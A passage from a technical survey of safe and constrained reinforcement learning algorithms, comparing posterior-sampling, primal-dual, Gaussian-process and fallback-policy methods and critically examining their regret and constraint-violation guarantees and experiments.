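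PSConRL was tested on three gridworlds. In Marsrover, a rover crosses a 4×4 or 8×8 grid to a goal, and each step on steep ground costs 1. The limits on average cost are 0.2 and 0.1. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The quick route pushes the box into a corner, where it costs 1 per step, and the limit on average cost is 0.6. The best policy in each case randomises between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one, so it still takes the risky route some of the time.

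Box comes from work on avoiding irreversible side effects. The agent can't get the box out of the corner within a single trip, but reaching the goal returns everything to its starting position, so the harm is temporary.

The 2024 comparison used C-UCRL, a cautious algorithm that overestimates costs, and two optimistic ones, UCRL-CMDP and FHA. The table shows how their proven bounds grow with $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

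| Algorithm | Regret | Net violation | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | $T^{3/4}$ | 0 | A safe policy and the transition probabilities |
| UCRL-CMDP | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | The run length |
| FHA | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | The run length and a bound on how much the starting state matters |
| CMDP-PSRL | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | A correct prior |
| PSConRL | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | A correct prior |

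PSConRL had the lowest regret in every environment, averaged over 50 runs on the small grid and 30 on the other two. UCRL-CMDP and FHA were too slow for the other two environments, so they ran only on the small grid, ten times each. UCRL-CMDP needs at least on the order of $(S^2A)^4$ operations per episode, which is about $10^{12}$ for 16 states and $7\times10^{16}$ for 64. PSConRL solves one linear program. In Box, C-UCRL settled on the safe route, and its regret grew almost linearly.

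On both Marsrover grids, PSConRL's violation was comparable to that of C-UCRL, the only method in the table with a zero-violation guarantee. That guarantee requires known transition probabilities and a safe policy for exploration, but Provodin and colleagues had C-UCRL estimate the probabilities and explore with a random policy. The result therefore doesn't show that PSConRL is as safe as C-UCRL would be with a known-safe policy.

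The comparison also depends on which competitors are included. The 2023 tests included ConRL, which is optimistic about both rewards and costs, and on the small grid its regret was indistinguishable from PSConRL's. The 2024 tests left it out. Provodin, Gajane and colleagues (2022) found in *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a version of ConRL reached the optimum in Marsrover sooner than their posterior samplers, which had to learn 1,024 transition probabilities on the small grid and 16,384 on the large one. In Box, with a limit of 0.2, only the posterior samplers reached the optimum, though they took somewhat longer to find a sensible policy. C-UCRL and the version of ConRL both reached the safe route after about 600,000 steps and stayed there.

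One of those samplers extended CMDP-PSRL to unknown rewards and costs. The 2024 comparison omits CMDP-PSRL as impractical, but this extension had already solved the same gridworlds without PSConRL's exploration rule. The evidence that the rule itself helps comes mainly from the two-state example.

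## Safe PSRL: tightening the constraint to bound expected violation

The guarantees for CMDP-PSRL and PSConRL allow net violation to grow like $\sqrt T$. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) lowers this bound to a constant for problems that restart after a fixed number of steps. Its algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts with a stricter cost limit than the real one and relaxes it as data accumulate. The later version, *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2025), has the same two bounds in its abstract.

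The learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, always from the same starting state, in a system with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, so the total cost of an episode is between 0 and $H$. The expected cost of an episode should not exceed a limit $C$. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities.

### One episode of the algorithm

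Write $V_r(\pi,p)$ and $V_c(\pi,p)$ for the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ over one episode in a model with transition probabilities $p$. In episode $k$ the learner does the following:

1. It draws a model $p_k$ from the posterior.
2. It picks the policy $\pi_k$ that maximises $V_r(\pi,p_k) - \frac{\lambda_k}{\eta_k}V_c(\pi,p_k)$, which is reward minus cost at a price of $\lambda_k/\eta_k$.
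3. It updates the price through $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + V_c(\pi_k,p_k) + \epsilon_k - C\}$, starting from $\lambda_1 = 0$.
4. It follows $\pi_k$ for $H$ steps and updates the posterior.

The remaining two quantities follow a fixed schedule:

$$\eta_k = (C-c_0)H\sqrt{k}, \qquad \epsilon_k = 5H^{1.5}S\sqrt{A}\;\frac{\log(SAHk)+1}{\sqrt{k\log(SAHk)}} .$$

Here $c_0$ is a cost below $C$ that the designer knows some policy can achieve, and $\epsilon_k$ is the tightening. The number $\lambda_k$ rises when the policy's cost in the drawn model exceeds the tightened limit $C-\epsilon_k$ and falls when the cost is below it.

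Unlike PSConRL, Safe PSRL needs no special rule for draws in which no policy meets the limit, because it never solves the constrained problem. A best policy exists for any value of the Lagrange multiplier, and the learner finds it by backward induction from the last step of the episode to the first.

Take $H = 10$, five states, two actions, $C = 5$ and $c_0 = 1$. In the first episode the price is zero, so the learner ignores cost altogether. Suppose it picks a policy with reward 9 and cost 8 in the drawn model. The formula gives $\epsilon_1 = 2{,}920$, so

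$$\lambda_2 = 0 + 8 + 2{,}920 - 5 = 2{,}923 .$$

In the second episode, $\eta_2$ is 56.6 and the penalty per unit of cost is 51.7. If the new draw includes the same policy and a cautious one with reward 2 and cost 1, their scores are about $-405$ and $-50$, so the learner picks the cautious one. Its cost is well under the real limit, but $\lambda$ still rises to 5,082 because $\epsilon_2$ is 2,163. The penalty per unit of cost in the third episode is 73.

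### How the tightening pays for model error

With a correct prior, the Bayesian regret in reward is at most of order

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{C-c_0}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If $p_*$ is the true model, the expected violation satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c(\pi_k,p_*)-C\big)\right] = O(1),$$

so its bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

The excess in one episode has two parts: the difference between the policy's cost in the true model and in the drawn one, and the excess over $C$ in the drawn model. By the update rule, the second part is at most $\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k-\epsilon_k$. Adding up all episodes, the $\lambda$ terms cancel except for the last one, which leaves

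$$\text{total excess} \;\le\; \text{total model error} + \lambda_{K+1} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\epsilon_k .$$

Kalagarla and colleagues use the analysis of Osband and colleagues to bound the expected model error by $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{30AK\log(SAHK)}$ plus a small constant. The schedule for $\epsilon_k$ is the derivative of a square root of the same form, so the tightenings add up to about $10H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK\log(SAHK)}$. In the example, after ten million episodes, the expected model error is at most 17.6 million and the tightenings total 32.2 million. The excess tightening also covers the growth of $\lambda$, which is of order $\sqrt K$ once the tightened limit is achievable.

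Tightening the constraint reduces the learner's reward. If the limit falls by $\epsilon$, the learner can still meet it by using a policy of cost $c_0$ for a share $\epsilon/(C-c_0)$ of episodes and the best policy under the original limit for the rest. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ in the example, that share is a tenth, so the loss is at most a tenth of the largest possible reward, or 1 per episode. The factor $1/(C-c_0)$ in the regret bound comes from this share.

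### How long the tightening lasts

The table follows the schedule for the same small problem.

| Episode | Tightening $\epsilon_k$ | Tightened limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,920 | −2,915 |
| 100 | 376 | −371 |
| 10,000 | 44.6 | −39.6 |
| 238,000 | 10 | −5 |
| 1,025,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,640,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 7,000,000 | 2 | 3 |

An episode's cost is at most 10, so the tightening exceeds the whole cost range for the first 238,000 episodes. The tightened limit is negative for about a million episodes, and no policy can meet a negative limit. During that time, the tightening only raises the weight on cost. If the lowest-cost policy has a cost of 1, the weight stays above 10 for more than five million episodes. At that weight, no gain in reward can justify one extra unit of expected cost, so the learner behaves almost as if its task were to minimise cost.

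The proof does not use this early caution to lower the violation bound. It splits the run at an episode $k_0$, after which $\epsilon_k$ is at most half of $C-c_0$, and before that point it bounds the drawn cost only by $H$. The violation bound therefore contains the term $k_0(H-C)$, which is the total violation if the learner exceeds the limit by the maximum amount in each of the first $k_0$ episodes.

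The value Kalagarla and colleagues give for $k_0$, $80H^3S^2A/(C-c_0)^2$, is too small. It equals 250,000 in the example, but $\epsilon_k$ is still 9.8 at that episode and doesn't fall to 2 until episode 7,000,000. The formula lacks a logarithmic factor. Restoring it doesn't change the form of the theorem, because $k_0$ still doesn't depend on $K$, but it raises the constant term $k_0(H-C)$ from 1.25 million to 35 million. With a constant that large, the theorem doesn't restrict violation at all during the first seven million episodes of a problem with five states.

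A sharper bound on the model error would allow a smaller tightening. Kalagarla and colleagues note that an earlier result on posterior sampling would replace $S$ with $\sqrt S$ in the regret bound if the prior consists of independent Dirichlet distributions. Goo and Hong's newer result drops that condition, but it may not apply directly because Safe PSRL needs a bound on the *cost* of a policy chosen with a penalty on that cost.

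### What a signed sum leaves out

Like the bound for PSConRL, this one covers only the net, or signed, total violation. With a cost limit of 1, two episodes with costs of 0.5 and 1.5 add up to zero violation, even though the second exceeds the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellations", and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner can be unsafe in every other episode and still have zero regret on this measure.

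Safe PSRL can produce this cancellation in practice, because backward induction normally returns a policy with one action for each state and step, whereas the best policy in a CMDP often has to randomise. Suppose the only useful policies are a careful one with expected cost 0.5 and a fast one with expected cost 1.5, and the limit is 1. Even if Safe PSRL knew the model exactly, it would play the fast policy while the dual variable was low and the careful one while it was high, so each would get about half the episodes in the long run. The signed total violation would stay bounded, but the total excess in episodes above the limit would grow by an average of about 0.25 per episode.

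The difference here is partly a matter of how violations are counted, because a policy that tossed a coin at the start of each episode would meet the limit in expectation every time and take the fast route just as often. Cancellation matters more when the bad episodes are consecutive. In the drawn models for the small problem above, five million cautious episodes leave the learner at least 15 million units below its total limit. It could then run three million episodes at the maximum cost before the signed total became positive. The violation bound alone wouldn't prevent this, though the rising penalty on cost should stop Safe PSRL long before then.

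Müller and colleagues compare this with a vehicle that crashes into a wall and then drives overly carefully in the next episode. They count only the positive part of each episode's excess and prove that a modified Lagrangian method keeps that sum growing more slowly than $K$. Their method rewards policies for being random and shrinks $\lambda$ slightly at every update, which damps the swings between safe and unsafe policies. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier method that bounds the positive sum by order $\sqrt K$ but is harder to compute. Neither bound is constant like Safe PSRL's, so the two kinds of guarantee are hard to rank. A growing bound on actual violations may well be more useful than a constant bound on a total in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

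### What averaging over the prior leaves out

The expectation in the violation bound also averages over worlds drawn from the prior. Suppose that 999 worlds in 1,000 end the run 10 units below their total limit, and the remaining one ends 9,000 units above. The expected violation is

$$0.999\times(-10) + 0.001\times 9{,}000 = -0.99 ,$$

so on average the learner is under the limit. Anyone in the rare world would see it differently. With a limit of 5 and a maximum cost of 10, an excess of 9,000 requires at least 1,800 episodes over the limit.

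If violations could not be negative, a bound on their average would also bound the violation in a rare world. With an average of at most 1, for example, a world with probability 0.001 could have a violation of at most 1,000. A signed sum gives no such bound, because ordinary worlds can be far enough below the limit to offset any excess in the rare one.

Bayesian regret in reward has the same weakness. The textbook *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes later algorithms, including SOS-PSRL and OPSRL, that add optimism to posterior sampling and have tight worst-case regret bounds. Those bounds are for reward, so a worst-case version of Safe PSRL would need a separate argument for the cost.

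### Whether the learner needs a safe policy

Kalagarla and colleagues present it as an advantage that Safe PSRL doesn't need to know a safe policy. Their assumption is that for every model $p$ in the support of the prior,

$$\min_\pi V_c(\pi,p) \le c_0 < C ,$$

with $c_0$ known. This is Slater's condition with a known margin, and it must hold in every model the prior allows. The policy that satisfies it may differ from model to model.

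The claim is correct but limited. Suppose the first action of a ten-step episode leads into one of two corridors. One has no cost and the other has a cost of 1 on each of the remaining nine steps, but the learner doesn't know which action leads where. In either world some policy has zero cost, so the assumption holds with $c_0 = 0$. But if the limit is 4, no single policy is safe in both worlds, since even choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives an expected cost of 4.5. Safe PSRL can still run without such a policy. If the two worlds are equally likely and the rewards don't favour either action, it has a 50% chance of spending the first episode in the costly corridor. After that episode, the learner knows which action leads to the cost-free corridor.

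With the usual prior of independent Dirichlet distributions, however, a learner that knows a safe policy exists can also find one. This prior allows models arbitrarily close to any set of transition probabilities, including one where every action leads to the most expensive state, meaning the state whose cheapest action costs the most. In that model, no policy does better than taking the cheapest available action at each step. This policy can't cost more in any other model, because no other model leads to worse states. So if the assumption holds for this prior, always taking the cheapest action costs at most $c_0$ in every model. The costs are known, so the learner could work out this policy before the first episode. The claim is therefore nontrivial only for priors that rule out some transitions, as in the corridor example, and the sharper regret bound for independent Dirichlet priors applies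 only where the learner could have had a safe policy from the start.

### OptPess-PrimalDual and DOPE

At least one method before Safe PSRL also worked without a known safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes two optimistic algorithms. OptPess-LP needs a known safe policy and has zero violation with high probability, while OptPess-PrimalDual needs only a known cost $c_0$ that some policy achieves. Kalagarla and colleagues describe this paper as requiring a safe policy, but only OptPess-LP does.

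Safe PSRL is close to OptPess-PrimalDual, but uses a sampled model instead of an optimistic one. The $\lambda$ update has the same form, $\eta_k$ is identical, and $\epsilon_k$ differs mainly in its dependence on $H$ and $S$. OptPess-PrimalDual estimates the transition probabilities from past counts, then adds a bonus to rewards and subtracts one from costs wherever data are scarce. This makes it optimistic about both reward and cost, so only the tightening makes it conservative. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it violates the constraint in early episodes.

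Its tightening is even larger. In the small problem, with a failure probability of 0.05, it exceeds the whole cost range for about 19 million episodes, compared with 238,000 for Safe PSRL. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next, which gives the learner ten times as many to estimate. They also assume that rewards and costs are unknown. In return, their bound on the signed total violation holds with high probability in any single world that satisfies the assumption, not just on average over a prior.

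*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) requires every episode's policy to have an expected cost within the limit. The learner is given a baseline policy and its expected cost $c_b$, which is below $C$. It plays the baseline for an initial period of order $S^2AH^4/(C-c_b)^2$ episodes, or about 31,000 in the small problem before constants and logarithms. It then adds a penalty to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions and plays only policies that meet the limit with this penalty included. To keep the learner exploring, DOPE also uses optimism, giving rarely tried actions a reward bonus and picking the most favourable model in its confidence set.

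The table leaves out logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with $K$.

| Algorithm | What it needs | What it guarantees about cost | Reward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe PSRL | A correct prior; an achievable cost $c_0$ in every model it allows | Bounded signed total, on average over the prior | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(C-c_0)$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | An achievable cost $c_0$ | Bounded signed total, with high probability | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(C-c_0)$ |
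| OptPess-LP | A safe policy of cost $c_0$ | Every policy within the limit, with high probability | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(C-c_0)$ |
| DOPE | A safe policy of cost $c_b$ | Every policy within the limit, with high probability | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/(C-c_b)$ |

DOPE's stronger guarantee doesn't worsen the regret bound much. The bound depends on $S$, $A$ and $K$ in the same way as Safe PSRL's, and the extra $\sqrt H$ may again be partly due to transition probabilities that vary by step. However, DOPE needs a safe baseline policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends this type of guarantee to problems with very many states, but it still assumes a strictly safe policy. The learner plays that policy only in episodes where its uncertainty about the policy is too large compared with the policy's safety margin. All the zero-violation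 methods the paper lists have regret that grows like $\sqrt K$ divided by the margin, and whether the division is necessary remains open.

### Experiments

Kalagarla and colleagues compared Safe PSRL with DOPE on a simulated streaming service, in which a base station sends packets to a device whose buffer holds up to ten. At each step, the learner chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty. Each use of the fast service counts as 1 toward the constraint, and the limit is 5 per ten-step episode, so the learner may use the fast service half the time on average. DOPE's baseline was the best policy for a limit of 1, and Safe PSRL used $c_0 = 1$.

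Over 400,000 episodes, Safe PSRL had much lower regret than DOPE. DOPE's regret grew almost linearly for a very long time because it relied on its baseline, while Safe PSRL's settled into $\sqrt K$ growth much earlier. The cumulative violation of both algorithms was negative for almost the whole run. Safe PSRL exceeded the limit in a few early episodes, which Kalagarla and colleagues attribute to the Lagrange multiplier starting at zero.

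These results use $\epsilon_k$ multiplied by 0.05 to avoid excessive pessimism. With the original values, the tightening would have stayed above 10 for about 1.3 million episodes, more than three times the length of the run. The reduced tightening falls below 10 after about 2,300 episodes and reaches 0.9 by the end. But it adds up to less than a tenth of the model-error bound it has to offset in the proof, so the theorem doesn't cover the tested algorithm.

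They also infer from the negative totals that almost every episode satisfied the constraint. That doesn't follow, since a learner that stays well below the limit early on can exceed it many times before the signed total turns positive. Bura and colleagues counted only the positive part of each episode's excess in their own streaming test, which used a buffer of 20 packets and 20 runs. DOPE and OptPess-LP had none, while an optimistic algorithm with no pessimism about cost had a large total. The same measure would have shown how often Safe PSRL was over the limit.

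The transition probabilities were fixed rather than drawn from the prior, so the experiment shows how Safe PSRL behaves in one environment, while the theorem concerns an average over many. Always choosing the slow service is also an obvious safe policy, because it incurs no constraint cost in any model, so the experiment doesn't test the learner when a safe policy exists but isn't known in advance. The comparison also leaves out OptPess-PrimalDual, the closest relative of Safe PSRL, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain over DOPE comes from posterior sampling and how much from the weaker safety requirement.

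## SBSRL and SOOPER: sampled models and fallback policies in continuous control

PSConRL and Safe PSRL learn a separate probability for every combination of state, action and next state. This doesn't work for a car, because its position and speed vary continuously and it almost never returns to exactly the same state. A table of counts would stay nearly empty. The learner needs a model that uses measurements at one speed to improve predictions at similar speeds.

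SBSRL and SOOPER, two algorithms published in 2026 by overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, use models of this kind. In both, the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f_*(x_t, a_t) + w_t ,$$

where $f_*$ is an unknown function and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with known standard deviation $\sigma$. The theory takes the costs as known. As in DOPE, every policy the learner runs must have an expected total cost of at most $C$, with high probability. A single unlucky run can still cost more.

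### Gaussian processes and the norm bound

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(z,z')$ sets how strongly the function's values at inputs $z$ and $z'$ are correlated. Each input combines a state and an action. After some measurements, the learner has a mean prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ for every input, including those it has never tried.

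With a common bell-shaped kernel of width 1, a prior standard deviation of 1 and measurement noise of 0.1, the standard deviation after a single measurement is about 0.1 at the measured input, 0.8 one unit away and almost 1 three units away.

The safety proofs assume that $f_*$ differs from a known prior mean by a function whose norm is at most $B$ in each coordinate, not that $f_*$ was drawn from this distribution. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm measures both how large a function is and how sharply it bends compared with the kernel. A bump of height 2 with the same shape as the kernel has norm 2, but a bell-shaped bump half as wide has infinite norm, so no value of $B$ covers it. With a linear kernel, the norm is the length of the parameter vector, so $B$ plays the same role as $S$ in the linear bandit sections.

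Given a valid $B$, the true function stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n(z)$ of the mean prediction everywhere and in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n + 1 + \log(d/\delta)\big)} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of state coordinates, and the information gain $\gamma_n$ measures how much the learner could have learned about the function from the data so far. With $B = 2$, $d = 4$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_n = 10$, the band extends about 7.5 standard deviations on each side. As in the linear model, the band is a confidence set built from Bayesian formulas.

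### ActSafe and the worst plausible model

The obvious way to use this band is to require a policy to stay within the cost limit for every function inside it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of both algorithms, does this. The learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs whichever qualifying policy passes through the most uncertain states. As the band narrows, more policies qualify. After these episodes, the learner maximises reward.

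As and colleagues argue that optimism and Thompson sampling don't meet the need to expand the safe set, because both concentrate on reward. Safe-LTS solved this in linear problems by using wider noise, but its proof relied on scaling actions down, and there is no obvious way to scale down a driving policy.

ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. A variant that planned with only the mean prediction reached a higher reward but was unsafe. Finding the worst function in the band is generally intractable, so the practical version of ActSafe approximates it, and the theorem does not cover that version.

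### SBSRL: one policy for many sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), replaces the worst case with a finite number of random draws. Write $V_c(\pi,f)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ if the dynamics are $f$. The algorithm, SBSRL, works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, it draws $M$ functions from the Gaussian process prior.
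2. At the start of each episode, it clips every drawn function to the current confidence band.
3. It considers only policies with $V_c(\pi, f^m) \le C - \Delta$ in all $M$ clipped models, where $\Delta$ is a tightening.
4. Among these, it also requires a minimum amount of model uncertainty along the predicted path, and runs the policy with the highest reward under the mean prediction.
5. It updates the Gaussian process with the new data. When no policy meets both requirements, it drops the uncertainty requirement and returns the best remaining policy.

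Suppose the tightened limit is 9.5 and there are three sampled models. A fast policy has costs of 7, 8 and 11 in them, and a moderate one has costs of 6, 8.5 and 9.2. SBSRL rejects the fast policy because it exceeds the limit in the third model. A learner that picked one of the three models at random and checked the limit only in that model would accept the fast policy two times out of three.

Unlike Safe-LTS, SBSRL uses its random draws for safety and not for reward, so it is only loosely a form of Thompson sampling.

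The uncertainty requirement replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase. It has no effect when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, as was the case in the first episode on the pendulum. There, SBSRL converged faster than two versions of ActSafe that first explored for three and five episodes.

### Why a single draw isn't enough

If the posterior is correct, the true model and a sampled one are interchangeable, as in PSRL. The true cost of a policy fixed in advance is therefore higher than its cost under a single sampled model about half the time. With 30 independent samples, the true cost is higher than all the sampled costs only if it is the largest of 31 interchangeable values, which has probability 1/31, or about 3%.

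But the learner chooses a policy that is safe in all the samples after seeing them, so the real risk may be higher. Scenario optimisation accounts for this selection effect, but it still needs the true dynamics to come from the same distribution as the samples.

SBSRL relies on a result that needs no such assumption, which Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. With enough draws, at least one is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true function at every input. The learner doesn't know which one, so it requires the policy to be safe under all of them. Clipping a draw to the band never moves it further from the true function, as long as the band contains that function. For example, if the true value is 1.0, the drawn value is 1.4 and the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, clipping reduces the error from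 0.4 to 0.2.

The tightening covers the remaining distance. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and $H$ steps per episode,

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d}\,H^2}{\sigma} .$$

A model error in one step can change the expected cost of the rest of the episode by at most $H$ times $\zeta\sqrt d/\sigma$, and this can happen in each of the $H$ steps. Less noise makes the tightening larger, because it makes two models easier to tell apart.

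The true cost is then at most the cost in the close model plus $\Delta$, and this sum is at most $C$. The argument holds for all policies at once, including those the learner chose after seeing the draws. Vignola and colleagues conclude that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the final policy and every policy run during learning satisfy the limit.

SBSRL also provably stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. It is nearly optimal only among policies that the learner can reach from an initially safe one through a continuous chain of policies that are safe with some margin. The guarantee therefore ignores any better policy that is separated from the initial one by a region of unsafe policies.

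### How many samples the proof needs

The calculation starts with the probability that a draw from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. This is the small-ball probability, written $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$, and $\phi$ is the small-ball exponent. Moving the target from zero to a function of norm at most $B$ reduces the probability by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. The $d$ coordinates have independent draws, so their probabilities multiply, and a single draw is close with probability at least

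$$p = e^{-d\,(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))} .$$

All $M$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives

$$M \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)} .$$

With $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives these numbers of samples:

| State coordinates | $B = 2$ | $B = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 444 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 66,000 | 9.8 million |
| 3 | 9.8 million | 18 billion |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 32 trillion |

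Raising $B$ from 2 to 3 as a precaution multiplies the four-coordinate figure by about 22,000. In the linear algorithms, an overly large $S$ only widens the confidence ellipsoid and the noise.

An exponent of 3 is also generous, and means that a draw stays within $\zeta$ of zero with a probability of 5%. If the prior standard deviation is 1, $\zeta$ must then be at least 0.06, even if the draw had to stay that close at only one input. For 100-step episodes with four coordinates and noise of 0.1, the tightening would be more than 12,000, while the total cost of an episode can't exceed 100.

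Reducing the tightening to 1 requires $\zeta = 0.000005$. The exponent is then at least 12.4, and the formula requires more than $10^{25}$ models. The theorem shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number is impractical for a problem of this size.

For small $\zeta$, Prajapat and colleagues show that the exponent grows at most like a power of $\log(1/\zeta)$ for the smooth squared-exponential kernel. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the available bound on the exponent grows like a power of $1/\zeta$, so the bound on the number of samples grows exponentially in that power. They developed the result for model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, acts once and plans again. Their controller keeps only the sampled models that remain consistent with what the system does. In an example with a simulated car, they predicted the range of possible paths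 with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples.

The bound is probably far stricter than safety requires. Under the bound, a useful sample must match the truth at every input, including states the car will never reach. But a policy can also be safe because a quite inaccurate sample happens to overestimate its cost.

### What 30 samples achieved

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses. With $\phi = 3$ and $B = 2$, the proof guarantees only an 18% probability that at least one of the 30 samples is close for one coordinate. For the four coordinates needed to describe the cart and pole, the guaranteed probability is about one in 16 million.

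SBSRL nevertheless stayed within the limit throughout training on both the pendulum and the cart, over five runs each, and nearly reached the best reward. The same planner broke the limit on both tasks when the constraint applied only to the mean prediction. For the cart, the learner started with earlier data so that it already had a safe policy. The planner also departs from the theory by penalising violations instead of excluding them.

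An ablation compared three ways of generating the samples:

- **Prior paths** follow the theory: the learner draws 30 functions once and clips them as data arrive.
- **Posterior paths** are new draws from the updated Gaussian process in each episode, also clipped.
- **TS1** draws a new, independent prediction error at every step of a simulated run.

All three earned similar rewards, and prior paths and TS1 caused no violations. Posterior paths caused small violations on the cart. The largest excess on a single test run averaged 0.025 across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.057, against a limit of 1.5. This mean and standard deviation are possible only if one training run produced all the violations, with a largest excess of about 0.13, so the result is weak evidence that posterior paths are less safe.

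Sampling from the posterior seems the natural choice because its samples are usually closer to the true model. The theory also covers posterior sampling if the learner recalculates the number of samples in each episode and divides the failure probability among episodes. But the bound of Prajapat and colleagues still uses the prior's small-ball exponent, so the narrower posterior improves it only slightly.

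The main experiments used TS1, which the theory doesn't cover. Independent errors partly cancel over a run. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with standard deviation 1, the total has a standard deviation of 10, but this rises to 100 if the model is wrong in the same way at every step, for instance because the motor is weaker than expected. TS1 could therefore miss persistent errors, although it caused no violations in these experiments.

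### SOOPER: returning to the prior policy

SBSRL has to certify a complete policy before running it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), instead starts with a safe but mediocre policy, called the prior policy, perhaps from a simulator or old data. The learner runs a newly learned policy for as long as it can still safely switch back to the prior policy.

The algorithm, SOOPER, discounts future costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Before each action $a_t$ in state $x_t$, it computes

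$$\Phi_t = \sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^t\, Q(x_t,a_t) .$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $Q(x_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking $a_t$ now and following the prior policy from then on. If $\Phi_t < C$, the learner takes the action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy until the episode ends. This check is similar to the budget test in conservative bandits, applied within a single episode.

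Suppose $C = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. At step 20, the discounted cost so far is 4 and the pessimistic future cost is 6, so $\Phi$ is $4 + 0.82\times 6 = 8.9$ and the learned policy continues. At step 30, the discounted cost so far is 6 and the pessimistic future cost is still 6, so $\Phi$ is $6 + 0.74\times 6 = 10.4$. This exceeds $C$, so the prior policy takes over.

To obtain $Q$, SOOPER simulates the prior policy in the mean model and adds $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ to the cost of each step, where $\|\sigma_n\|$ measures the model's uncertainty. This avoids searching for the worst plausible model, but the $\lambda$ in the theorem is very large. With four coordinates, $\gamma = 0.99$, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 and the confidence band above, it is about 22,000. At that value, an uncertainty of 0.000005 per step would use up the whole budget of 10. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was a tunable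 setting. On the cart task, larger values kept the learner within the limit more consistently but lowered its rewards.

The learned policy trains in simulated episodes that end wherever the switch to the prior policy would occur. The learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn, which gives it an incentive to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can therefore find the policy without handling a constraint. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

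SOOPER uses optimism rather than posterior draws to learn its policy, but a Thompson sampler could supply the learned policy instead, as it could with the tests in conservative bandits.

### What the switching rule guarantees

Wendl and colleagues state that if the confidence band is valid, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every episode satisfies the expected-cost limit. They also bound cumulative regret over $N$ episodes by order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest possible information gain from about $N\log N$ measurements. The reward guarantees for ActSafe and SBSRL cover only the final policy.

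The safety proof seems to have a gap, because it treats the time of the switch as fixed when it is random. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the prior policy alone would incur no cost. The learned policy proposes a shortcut that is harmless half the time and otherwise leaves the car where even the prior policy will incur a cost of 18. The expected cost is 9, so the rule allows the shortcut. If it goes well, the cost so far is still zero, and the rule allows another shortcut with the same odds.

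Ignoring discounting, the expected cost of this plan is $9 + \tfrac12\times 9 = 13.5$, which is over the limit. With more shortcuts, the expected cost approaches 18. The problem remains even if the learner knows the dynamics exactly, because lucky outcomes restore the budget while unlucky ones can exceed it.

The problem disappears without noise, because the predicted cost of returning to the prior policy then equals the actual cost. One possible fix would be to count each risky action's expected extra cost, 9 in this example, and to keep counting it even after a good outcome. The second shortcut would then fail the test.

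### SOOPER's experiments

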